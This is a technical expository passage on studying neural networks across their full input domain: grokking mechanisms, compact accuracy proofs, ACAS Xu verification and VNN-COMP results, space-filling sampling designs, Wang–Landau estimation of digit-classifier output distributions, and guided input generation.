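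For each pair (a, b), the network returns 113 logits, or raw scores, one for each possible answer c. Nanda and colleagues applied a two-dimensional Fourier transform to the logits over all pairs. Aliasing, which made a sine of frequency 195 look like one of frequency 5 on a grid of 200 points, is harmless here. The network has no inputs between the whole numbers, so two waves that match on all of them are the same function. Only 20 components of the transform were large, and they came from just five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines,

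logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits.

Every cosine in this sum equals 1 when c is the correct answer. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full cycle of 113. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so its sum is clearly lower than the correct answer's.

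The outputs alone do not show how the network produces these regularities. A network that had memorised all 12,769 sums would give the same table of answers. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports two different algorithms, "Clock" and "Pizza", even among networks that have learned a general method. Nanda and colleagues therefore examined the weights and the activity of the hidden units. They found that the network turns each number into sines and cosines, combines them using the standard trigonometric formulas for a sum of two angles, and gets the answer from the result. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the network's error measure by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged.

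The full table of logits also contained evidence of the general method well before the test accuracy rose, which shows how much a summary of the outputs can hide. Nanda and colleagues took the logits from earlier in training and kept only the constant term and the waves in a + b at the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the error of this filtered output began to fall while the ordinary test error stayed flat. But they knew which frequencies to keep only because they had analysed the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually analyse the finished network before they define such measures, and have demonstrated them most completely in grokking.

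### Proofs shorter than the full list

Understanding the mechanism can also make it unnecessary to evaluate every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. They chose four because it was the longest sequence length for which they could feasibly check every input, a total of 64^4 = 2^24, or about 16.8 million.

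Running a network on every sequence proves its exact accuracy and identifies every error. Accuracy averaged 99.92%, which leaves about 13,000 errors per network. Gross and colleagues then looked for ways to prove a lower bound on accuracy with less computation. They inspected the weights and found that the attention on a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one, and that the networks then copy the number with the most attention.

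One proof uses only a little of this structure. Any sequence has simpler versions that keep its largest number and its last number and contain at most one other value from it. For this kind of network, if the answers to all the simpler versions are correct, the answer to the original must be correct too. The proof therefore checks far fewer cases, and it also reuses intermediate results.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
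|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Simpler sequences only | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Using more of the mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, but it only guarantees that a network gets at most about 790,000 sequences wrong. The guarantees weaken because the proof must use the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Small leftover errors in several matrices can add up to a useless bound, even when they nearly cancel in the real network. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle to using the method on larger models.

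*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a test of explanations. An accurate and simple explanation should give a tight bound on accuracy from a short computation. A small input space is also useful here because brute force gives the true accuracy, which can be compared with each bound. The paper lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

### How far enumeration reaches

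Suppose a computer can evaluate a network on a million inputs per second.

| Domain | Number of inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Boolean inputs | 128 | 0.13 milliseconds |
| Pairs of numbers modulo 113 | 12,769 | 13 milliseconds |
| 4 numbers from 0 to 63 | 2^24 | 17 seconds |
| 25 Boolean inputs | 2^25 | 34 seconds |
| 40 Boolean inputs | 2^40 | 13 days |
| 60 Boolean inputs, or 10 numbers from 0 to 63 | 2^60 | 36,500 years |

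Each extra Boolean input doubles the time needed to enumerate every case, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more inputs in the same time. The 2^25 black-and-white images of 5×5 pixels and the 10^8 sequences of eight decimal digits are easy to enumerate. Enumerating all black-and-white images of 28×28 pixels would take about 3 × 10^222 years.

### A fixed set of images in place of the domain

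To apply the same approach to image networks, researchers replace the full domain with a short list of images and describe each function by its labels on those images. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with ten MNIST images. With two classes, these have 2^10 = 1,024 possible labellings, so the researchers could estimate each labelling's probability by drawing 10^7 random networks and counting how often it appeared. They also used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which have 2^1000 labellings, too many to estimate by counting. For these they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that random networks approach as their layers become very wide. Labellings with higher probability again tended to be simpler.

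Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, applied the definition to trained networks. In their main experiment, they trained a network to separate even from odd digits on 10,000 MNIST images and recorded its labels on 100 test images. They kept only networks that made no errors on the training images, so the functions could differ only in their test labels, which left 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible functions. They trained the network up to a million times from different random starting parameters, and 90% of the runs produced one of a few tens of functions. A Gaussian process fitted to the same training data gave high probability to the same functions. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias present before training is the main reason the networks generalise, though Pakman and colleagues object that the argument relies on strong assumptions,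 such as infinitely wide layers.

Mingard and colleagues call their definition a coarse-graining of the functions on all possible images. It keeps 100 bits, plus the fact that the network fits the training set. It discards the network's label for every other image, whether a new digit, a photograph or static. It also discards the size of the score, so a digit that the network barely classifies as odd counts the same as one with a very high score.

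The probability of a "function" in this sense is therefore the total probability of all the full functions that share its 100 labels. This probability depends on which images are on the list and how many there are. Adding images can split one function into several, and a long enough list would probably give almost every trained network a unique string of labels. The method relies on counting repeated results, which occur partly because the list is short.

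Evaluating only a list of images also affects the measure of complexity. For images, both papers use the critical sample ratio, the fraction of listed images that have another image close by with a different label. The nearby images are not on the list, so two networks with identical strings can have different ratios. This cannot happen with seven Boolean variables, because every neighbour of an input is also one of the 128 inputs evaluated.

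Identical strings still limit how much two networks are likely to differ on similar images. If two networks disagree on a proportion p of the data distribution, they agree on all of 100 images drawn independently from it with probability (1 − p)^100, which is 37% when p is 1% and 5% when p is 3%. A match on 100 images is therefore good evidence that the networks disagree on no more than about 3% of such images, but it doesn't limit how often they disagree on other kinds of images.

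## Five inputs: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Five continuous inputs have infinitely many combinations, and even a fine grid over them takes a lot of computation. But five is few enough that a program can sometimes prove what a network does everywhere in a region. A long-running test case is a family of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3.

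Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from an earlier design that stored a score for every advisory in a large table. In flight, the system would find the table entry nearest to the sensor readings and issue the advisory with the best score. The table was a grid of 120 million points in seven variables, with five scores at each point. It took up more than 2 GB even after engineers had made it 180 times smaller by removing points where the scores varied smoothly.

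Two of the seven variables take only a few values in the networks: the previous advisory (five values) and the time until loss of vertical separation (nine values). Each of the 45 combinations has about 2.7 million table points, as many as a grid with about 19 values for each of the other five variables, which are the continuous inputs. The ranges below are the widest that *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used to check the networks.

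| Input | Range | Spacing, 10 values | Spacing, 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet | 6,076 feet | 608 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | full circle | 36° | 3.6° |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | full circle | 36° | 3.6° |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second | 110 | 11 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second | 120 | 12 |

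Certified aircraft computers had too little memory for the table, so Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce it. Their first network had about 600,000 parameters and needed 2.4 MB. They evaluated it at every point of the table, and its best advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the points. It also took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of values of the two remaining variables. Each has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs and about 11,000 parameters. The version that Katz and colleagues checked has 300 ReLUs per network, and the lowest score, rather than the highest, marks the best advisory.

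In 10 million simulated encounters, the small networks did about as well as the table. Near mid-air collisions occurred in 0.01451% of encounters with the networks and 0.01472% with the table. These rates are averages over the encounters the simulator generates, and Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state.

### What a grid shows

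A grid with ten values per input has 10^5 = 100,000 points, and one with a hundred values per input has 10^10. At a million evaluations per second, one network takes a tenth of a second to evaluate on the first grid and just under three hours on the second. Both are practical, but either grid can still miss the situations that matter most.

One requirement that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network should never return "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The requirement applies to a region with distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within about 3.4° of straight ahead, nearly opposite headings and high speeds. A grid of 100,000 points over the whole domain, with each point at the centre of its cell, has no points in this region because its shortest distance is 3,038 feet. The grid of 10^10 points has 800 there, all at 1,519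 feet and with the same intruder heading.

An investigator can instead place the whole grid inside the region, where ten values of distance are only 30 feet apart. But even if the network meets the requirement at all 100,000 points, it may fail between them, because three ReLUs acting on one input can produce a spike narrower than the gap between grid values.

To turn the grid into a proof, the investigator needs a limit on the rate of change. Let g be the score for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest score among the other advisories, so that the requirement holds wherever g is positive. Rescale the region so that each input runs from 0 to 1. If g has Lipschitz constant L, the error bound from the first section means that a grid with spacing h proves the requirement when

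g(x) > Lh/2 at every grid point x.

With ten values per input, g must exceed L/20 at every grid point. Using a hundred values lowers this threshold to L/200 but multiplies the number of grid points by 100,000. The method becomes impractical where two advisories have nearly equal scores, or where the only known upper bound on L is much larger than the network's true rate of change.

### Checking a whole region at once

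A verifier is a program that uses the network's weights instead of its recorded outputs. It searches a region for an input that violates a requirement, and either returns one or shows that none exists.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a tiny network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the absolute value of x. The aim is to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each of the two ReLUs outputs something between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2, but this bound is too loose. Splitting the problem into two cases tightens it. If x is zero or more, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so this proves the bound without evaluating the network at any point.

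The same approach works for larger networks. Each case fixes every ReLU as on or off, which makes the network linear, so the question becomes whether a list of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can answer that for all inputs in the case at once. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 on-off combinations, or about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

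Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU's definition, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, which can settle other ReLUs without splitting on them. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

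| Requirement | Networks | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours in total |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 hours |
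| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | none | timed out |

The proof for "strong right" covers every combination of real-valued inputs in its region, but that region is only about six billionths of the domain by volume. The query that timed out covered the whole domain.

The counterexample was an input at which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same kind of discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. But a violation does not always mean that the network is at fault. Another requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks they tested on this requirement, 35 violated it. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory.

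The proofs also depend on the software. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say their checks on rounding errors increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

### Current verifiers

The ACAS Xu networks are now a regular benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the benchmark combines 45 networks and ten requirements into 186 queries. These queries originally took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. The competition allows 116 seconds per query. A tool that proves the "strong right" requirement within that limit takes less than 1/160 of the time Reluplex took, though on different hardware.

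*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) kept the same limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track within their time limits. That total covers 24 benchmarks, some with far larger networks, so it is not a success rate for ACAS Xu. Older benchmarks do seem to have become easier, however. The proposers of one 2026 benchmark consider many existing queries too easy or too hard to test modern tools well, and they generate harder versions of old ones, including some from ACAS Xu.

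The best tools use a graphics processor to calculate bounds on the network's outputs over a whole region, and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. For small networks, some tools split the input region itself into smaller boxes. These boxes resemble a grid that is fine only where it needs to be, but each box has bounds that hold for every input inside it, not just an output value at its centre.

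The competition also shows that finding violations is much easier than ruling them out. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a violation by following the slope of the network's output, then makes one attempt at a proof using bounds. It found 1,007 violations to the winner's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Anyone can check a claimed violation by evaluating the network once, but a claimed proof is harder to check, and verifiers make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to supply proofs.

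One entry, SobolBox, uses only point sampling. It evaluates the network at evenly scattered points, searches for more extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and checks whether the range of outputs it found includes a violation. If not, it reports that the requirement holds. The true range may be wider, so Ladner and colleagues' report describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox came twelfth of thirteen tools in 2026, although it entered fewer than half of the benchmarks.

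### Spreading the same number of points differently

Statisticians who design computer experiments, in which each run of a simulation may take a long time, have developed alternatives to the even grid. A Latin hypercube with n points divides the range of every input into n equal slices and puts exactly one point in each slice. Building one starts with shuffling the numbers from 1 to n separately for each input. The ith number in an input's shuffled list is the ith point's slice for that input, and the point's position within the slice is random.

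A five-input grid of 100,000 points tests only ten distances, each 10,000 times. A Latin hypercube of the same size tests 100,000 distances, and as many values of every other input. Suppose a network gives wrong outputs whenever the distance falls within a band 1% as wide as the full range. The band can lie between two grid values, where no grid point will fall in it. A Latin hypercube puts about 1,000 points in the band. Uniform sampling also puts about 1,000 there, give or take about 30, so most of this benefit comes from not repeating values.

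A Latin hypercube has a clearer advantage over random draws when the goal is an average. Any quantity g can be split into a constant, a function of each input alone, and a remainder r that depends on inputs in combination:

g(x) = μ + g₁(x₁) + … + g₅(x₅) + r(x).

A Latin hypercube samples each input almost evenly, so the errors from the single-input functions g₁, …, g₅ nearly vanish. For large n, this cuts the variance of the estimated average from σ²/n to about σᵣ²/n, where σᵣ² is the variance of the remainder. The standard error falls by a factor of about three if the single-input functions account for 90% of the variance of g, but it does not fall if g depends only on combinations of inputs.

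The ACAS Xu inputs matter in combination. Julian and colleagues describe a penalty on the "clear of conflict" advisory that can apply when the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if both kept flying straight. Calculating that closest approach requires all five inputs.

A grid covers the domain better than a Latin hypercube of the same size. If the domain is divided into 100,000 cubes, each a tenth as wide as the domain along every axis, a grid puts one point in every cube, while a Latin hypercube leaves about 37% of them empty, much like random draws. If the network goes wrong throughout one of these cubes and nowhere else, the grid will find the fault, but the Latin hypercube may miss it.

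Low-discrepancy sequences have some of the strengths of both designs. Discrepancy measures how far the share of points in a box can differ from the box's share of the domain. The Sobol sequence, which SobolBox uses, keeps this difference small by filling in halves, then quarters, then eighths of each range. With two inputs, each cell of a 4×4 grid contains exactly one of the first 16 points, and so does each of 16 equal slices of either input's range.

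With five inputs the guarantee is weaker but still useful. Dividing three inputs into quarters and two into eighths cuts the domain into 4,096 equal boxes, each containing exactly 32 of the first 2^17 = 131,072 points. With random draws, the number in each box would typically differ from 32 by about 6.

This evenness fades quickly as inputs are added. With ten inputs, the corresponding guarantee applies only to boxes that contain 2^23 points each, so it does not cover samples of fewer than about 8.4 million points. Any other arrangement also soon reaches a limit. Splitting each of d inputs in half creates 2^d boxes, so 100,000 points could reach all 65,536 boxes with 16 inputs, but not all 131,072 with 17.

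Some of the advantage over random draws can remain with many more inputs if they mostly act separately. A Latin hypercube samples each input evenly, whether there are five or 5,000, and removes most of the error from the single-input functions. It cannot sample all the combinations evenly, so its advantage shrinks as more of the variation in the output comes from inputs acting together.

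## 784 pixels: sampling all possible images of a digit classifier

A classifier of 28×28 images has 784 inputs, far too many for the grids and low-discrepancy sequences that work with five. Liu and colleagues nevertheless built a sampler to estimate the output distribution of networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, over all possible images, including static, with every image weighted equally.

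The plainest defence of this weighting is in a follow-up by the same group, *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It borrows a principle from physics, equal a priori probabilities, which treats all possible states of a system as equally likely when nothing is known to favour one over another. A test set is a tiny part of the domain, and its contents depend on the habits and guesses of the people who collected it. A network open to the public may receive kinds of input that nobody thought to collect, and counting over the whole domain includes them all.

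The analogy with physics is weaker than it looks. Physicists can check the principle's predictions against measurements of real gases and magnets. We have no comparable evidence that the images people send to a digit classifier are spread evenly over all possible images, and we have good reason to think they are not.

The effect of weighting all images equally also depends on the image format. Suppose we sampled 56×56 images, all equally likely, and shrank each to 28×28 by averaging blocks of four pixels. The brightness of each resulting pixel would have a standard deviation of about 37, half the value for images drawn directly at 28×28. Both procedures weight every image in their domain equally, but they would give different output distributions for the same classifier.

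### Searching for rare outputs

Uniform sampling is too slow to find rare outputs, and physicists have the same difficulty with rare states of matter. *Machine Learning the Density of States* (Weigel, Riedel and Zierenberg, 2024) gives the example of states in the coexistence region of a phase transition, which almost never appear in standard simulations. Wang and Landau published an algorithm for such problems in 2001, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to neural networks by replacing the physical configuration with an image and its energy with the network's logit.

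Let ρ(z) be the number of images whose logit falls in bin z, where each bin is one unit wide. The sampler estimates the logarithm of this number, S(z) = ln ρ(z), because the counts themselves are too large to handle. It starts with an estimate of zero for every bin and changes one image step by step:

1. Run the network on the current image and note the bin z of its logit.
2. Propose a new image that differs in one pixel, and note its bin z′.
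3. Move to the new image with probability min(1, e^(S(z) − S(z′))), using the current estimates of S. Otherwise keep the old image.
4. Add a fixed amount to the estimate of S for the bin of whichever image is now current, and add one to that bin's count of visits.
5. Once all bins have similar numbers of visits, reset the visit counts to zero, halve the fixed amount and continue from the existing estimates.

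Step 3 favors bins that the sampler has rarely visited, because their estimates are still low. Each visit raises the bin's estimate, which makes another visit less likely. If the estimates stopped changing, the sampler would visit each bin in proportion to ρ(z)·e^(−S(z)). This is the same for every bin only if S(z) equals ln ρ(z) plus a constant, so once the visits are even, the differences between the estimates give the ratios between the counts ρ(z).

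Suppose one bin contains a million images and another contains one. Uniform sampling would reach the second bin about once in a million draws. The Wang–Landau sampler keeps raising its estimate for the first bin until it is about 13.8 higher than the estimate for the second, and then visits both equally often. Since e^13.8 is about a million, the difference gives the ratio of the bin sizes, which we didn't need to know in advance.

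In the original algorithm, step 2 picks a pixel at random and gives it a random new value. Starting from static, almost every such change produces more static with nearly the same logit. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the changes with a method called Gibbs-With-Gradients, which uses the slope of the estimate with respect to each pixel. By the chain rule, the slope of −S is

−(dS/dz) · (∂z/∂xᵢ).

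The first factor shows whether higher or lower logits have had fewer visits, and the second shows how changing pixel i would move the logit. The estimate of S is a set of separate bars with no slope, so the sampler first interpolates between them. An image has 784 pixels, each with 255 alternative values, so there are 199,920 possible single-pixel changes. One gradient calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect of each change, and the sampler favours those likely to lead to a less visited bin.

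Favouring some changes would distort the counts if nothing corrected for it. The acceptance probability therefore becomes

min(1, e^(S(z) − S(z′)) · q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)),

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing image x′ from image x. If the method readily proposes a change but would rarely propose its reverse, the second factor is small and the sampler accepts the change less often.

### The check on 5×5 images

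Liu and colleagues first tested the sampler on images small enough that they could count every possible one. They cropped zeros and ones from MNIST, shrank them to 5×5 pixels, and made each pixel black or white depending on whether it was darker or lighter than average. They trained a small convolutional network on these images, which reached a test accuracy of 99.7%, and then ran it on all 2^25 possible images.

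After the researchers shifted the sampler's estimates to match at the highest point, the two histograms were almost identical, each with one very wide peak centred near −5, on the side of the digit zero. They had expected most images to score near 0, the point of greatest uncertainty, with smaller peaks on either side for the two digits. The sampled images also suggested a simple rule. Those with positive logits tended to have white pixels in the centre, as a one does, and those with very negative logits had black pixels there.

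This is good evidence that the sampler works on a small problem, but the full-size problem is much harder. In a domain of 2^25 images, one non-empty bin can contain at most e^17.3 times as many images as another. With 28×28 greyscale images, the ratio can be as large as e^4347, and the sampler has to build up the difference in its estimates by changing one pixel at a time.

### What the digit classifier does with static

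The main experiment used a convolutional network trained on full-size MNIST zeros and ones, with 97.8% test accuracy. The network classifies an image as a one if its logit is positive and as a zero if it is negative. The test images had logits between −20 and 12. Most possible images had logits around −55, and the estimated number of images at each logit fell steadily as the logit rose from there to 18, the highest the sampler reached.

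The standard formula for turning a logit z into a probability of "one" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This gives about two in a billion at −20, the lowest score for a test image, and about 10^−24 at −55. By this measure, the network assigns ordinary static a higher probability of being a zero than it assigns any real zero in the test set.

Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because static is closer to zeros than to ones. They report an average distance from static of 0.3121 for zeros and 0.3236 for ones, while calling for more rigorous experiments. The figures are consistent with a mean squared difference per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Under that measure, a pixel of brightness x has an expected distance from uniform noise of

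1/3 − x(1 − x),

which is 1/3 for both black and white pixels and smaller for grey ones. The difference between the digits then shows only that zeros have more grey pixels, presumably because they have longer edges. It is a weak explanation for a score of −55.

The way the network receives its input may matter more. It has a separate input for each of the 256 brightness levels of a pixel, so its design doesn't encode that level 127 is close to level 128. Levels that are rare in pictures of digits are common in static, and training may have had little effect on how the network responds to them. A network that took brightness as a single number might respond to static quite differently. Liu and colleagues describe their results as specific to the models they trained.

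Liu and colleagues divided the logits into groups five units wide and collected 200 images from each, making 50,000 pixel changes between images to avoid near copies. They inspected hundreds of images from the most positive group and several negative ones and found no recognisable digit. Black backgrounds were more common at higher logits, which they take as a sign that the network relies heavily on the background to classify images.

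The range from −20 to 12 must contain some digits, since the test images fall within it. Finding none in 200 independent draws from a group would only show, with 95% confidence, that digits make up less than about 1.5% of its images. Still, a logit typical of a real digit does not show that the input is a digit, because the network also gives such logits to a great many unrecognisable images.

The sampler explored much faster with gradients. With them, it covered logits from −55 to 18 within its first two rounds, where a round ends when the visit counts are even enough. With random proposals, it covered only −55 to −53, or three of the 74 bins, in 60 million steps. Those steps took about ten days and included about 76,000 proposed changes per pixel. The sampler with random proposals never converged, so the comparison shows how fast the two samplers explored, but not whether they would eventually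 agree.

### A ratio larger than the number of images

According to the preprint, images with higher logits are much rarer than those at the peak, by a factor of e^2000 for logits near −20 and e^5500 for logits near 18.

The second figure cannot be a ratio of counts. There are 256^784 possible images, and

784 × ln 256 ≈ 4,347,

so the total is about e^4347. If a single image scored near 18 and all the others scored near −55, the ratio would still be only e^4347. The reported figure is too large by a factor of at least e^1153, or about 10^500. The first figure is possible, since it would leave room for up to e^2347 images near −20, but it comes from the same run and may be inflated too.

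Slow movement between bins could cause an error of this kind. The sampler adds to the estimate for its current bin at every step, even when it rejects the proposed change. If it gets stuck for a long time among images near −55, the estimate there will rise too far. Later rounds can correct this, but each makes smaller adjustments than the one before. The test for moving to the next round is also loose, because it only requires the difference between the most and least visited bins to be smaller than the average number of visits. With an average of 100, for example, visits could range from 60 to 150. A result can therefore pass the sampler's test and still be far from the true counts, though this doesn't prove where the excess came from.

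Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that their combined method converges, although both of the methods it combines are guaranteed to. They had particular trouble with a ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier that got every test image right. The sampler found logits from about −220 to −33 and then a sharp drop, so they ran it separately on the range from −30 to 20. The sampler had still not converged, and they drew no conclusions about that network's output distribution.

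The work later appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In the abstracts of both the preprint and the ICML version, Liu and colleagues report that the two networks gave very negative logits to most unrecognisable images, without giving a ratio. For the convolutional network, this claim fits everything the sampler found and does not depend on the exact counts. The claim is more tentative for the ResNet, given the caution in the preprint.

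### Asking people to score the samples

The follow-up study helps to test whether the sampler fails to produce digits whatever the network. It applies a similar sampler to several networks and asks people to score the resulting images from 0 (nothing like the target digit, here a one) to 1 (clearly a one).

| Network | Logits | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 9 to 12 | 0 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 14 to 17 | 0.48 to 0.73 |
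| ResNet whose training included noise | 40 to 43 | 0.83 to 0.90 |

The sampler also found recognisable images for a ResNet trained as a generative model, which learns how likely an image is as well as how to separate two classes. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that the sampler did not cause the convolutional network's failure. Their argument is persuasive about the images, but it does not show that the estimated counts are right, because nobody can check those on full-size images.

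The researchers combined the scores with the counts to estimate precision, the proportion of true ones among all images that score at or above a threshold λ:

precision(λ) = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), with both sums over z ≥ λ.

Here r(z) is the average human score in bin z. Because the counts differ so much between bins, the precision depends almost entirely on the largest bin above the threshold. If every bin held a million times as many images as the next one up, the precision would equal the score in the lowest bin above the threshold to within about one part in a million. An error in that ratio would hardly matter, as long as the sampler identified the largest bin correctly.

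Recall, the proportion of all true ones that score above the threshold, is more sensitive to errors in the counts. Nobody knows how many of the possible images are ones, so the study can only compare networks by the sum of r(z)ρ(z). An error of e^1000 in the counts would carry over directly into that comparison.

The convolutional network's precision was close to zero, yet it performed very well in ordinary tests against other collections of images. Given a random picture of a handwritten 1 and a random picture from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, it gave the handwritten 1 the higher score 99.88% of the time. The ResNet trained with noise did so 99.91% of the time. The two networks differed by only 0.03 percentage points on collected pictures, but the human scores of their sampled images were close to 0 for the convolutional network and about 0.9 for the ResNet.

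These figures do not conflict, because they describe different inputs. A network trained to tell zeros from ones learns which of the two is more likely, given that the picture is one or the other. Training on digits alone doesn't teach it how to classify static. Liu and colleagues similarly say that a classifier would also have to learn the distribution of the data to recognise inputs that don't belong to it. They speculate that a classifier that was right on every possible image would also be a perfect generative model, since sampling the images that give its highest outputs would produce only genuine digits.

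The follow-up found the same problem with a classifier of photographs, a ResNet that separated aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 with 93.34% accuracy. About 100 samples were inspected in each of 299 bins, and almost none were recognisable. Again, the output distribution had not converged.

The researchers tried to replace the human scorers with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated and real images by the features that another network extracts from them. Lower values mean closer matches. The convolutional network's unrecognisable images scored 346 to 365 and the noise-trained ResNet's clear ones scored 360 to 376, so by this measure the unrecognisable images were, if anything, closer to real digits. The network that extracts the features had never been checked on such images, so using it to judge another network on the whole domain relies on its own untested behaviour there.

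### Inputs generated to answer a question

An investigator who wants examples of one particular behaviour does not need to estimate the whole output distribution. Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, describe a general way to search for them. The investigator writes a guidance function G(x) that is low for inputs that show the behaviour and high for the rest. The sampler then draws inputs with probability proportional to

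e^(−G(x)/τ).

The temperature τ sets how strongly the sampler favours low values of G. An input whose G is 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn when τ is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when τ is 0.1. To draw from this distribution, Kıral and colleagues repeatedly move an input a small step towards lower G, add random noise, and accept or reject the result by a rule that keeps the long-run proportions correct.

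To find inputs on which two classifiers with labels 0 and 1 disagree, they use

G(x) = ℓ(y(x), 1 − ŷ(x)) + R(x).

Here y(x) and ŷ(x) are the two predictions, and ℓ measures how far apart its two arguments are. Since 1 − ŷ(x) is the opposite of the second classifier's prediction, the first term is low when the classifiers disagree. The optional term R(x) can keep the search close to a chosen example. Another guidance function finds risky predictions, meaning inputs near a classifier's decision boundary, by measuring the distance between the classifier's output and the cutoff between the classes. With more than two classes, the search is instead for inputs whose predicted probabilities are as evenly spread as possible.

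They illustrate both on points in a plane that form two concentric circles, one for each class. They trained two support vector machines, which are classifiers that fit a boundary between classes, using a different family of curves for each. The sampler found that the two classifiers disagreed near the centre, where there were no training points. The search for risky predictions found that one classifier had an unexpected extra boundary, a small ring in the middle. Held-out points from the circles would have missed both problems, since none of them lie there. A grid would also have found both, since there are only two inputs, but the guided search, unlike a grid, can still work with many inputs.

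An unrestricted search over images runs into the problem of static again, because many implausible images may also have low values of G. Kıral and colleagues therefore search over the inputs of a decoder, a network trained on real images to turn a short list of numbers into a picture. The sampler varies these numbers, and the classifier takes the resulting picture as input.

In *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán use a similar restriction to study a single unit of an image classifier. They define the unit's inverse set as all natural-looking images that activate it between two chosen levels. Earlier methods usually looked for the one image that activates a unit most, but real photographs rarely activate a unit that strongly. Choosing a range lets an investigator compare images that activate the unit weakly with those that activate it strongly.

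Their method looks for images that satisfy the limits while being as different from each other as possible:

maximise Σᵢⱼ ‖E(G(cᵢ)) − E(G(cⱼ))‖², subject to z₁ ≤ f(G(cᵢ)) ≤ z₂ for every i.

In this formula, G is an image generator that turns a list of numbers cᵢ into a picture, and f is the activation of the unit. E summarises a picture by features from the early layers of a classifier, because comparing pixels directly proved too sensitive to small changes. Optimising hundreds of images together takes too much memory, so the method first finds ten that satisfy the limits, which took about four minutes on one graphics processor. It then moves them in small steps, keeping each new set different from the earlier ones, until it has 500 images.

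The samples for the volcano unit in CaffeNet, an older photograph classifier, included lava flowing over land and into water, and clouds of ash. Images with low activations still showed volcanoes, but those with high activations had more lava and smoke. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán conclude that lava and smoke increase the activation. The samples make this plausible, though other features may have changed along with the lava and smoke, and the generator determines which volcanoes the method can draw. Like the decoder used by Kıral and colleagues, the generator makes the search depend on collected data, even though the search was meant to go beyond them.

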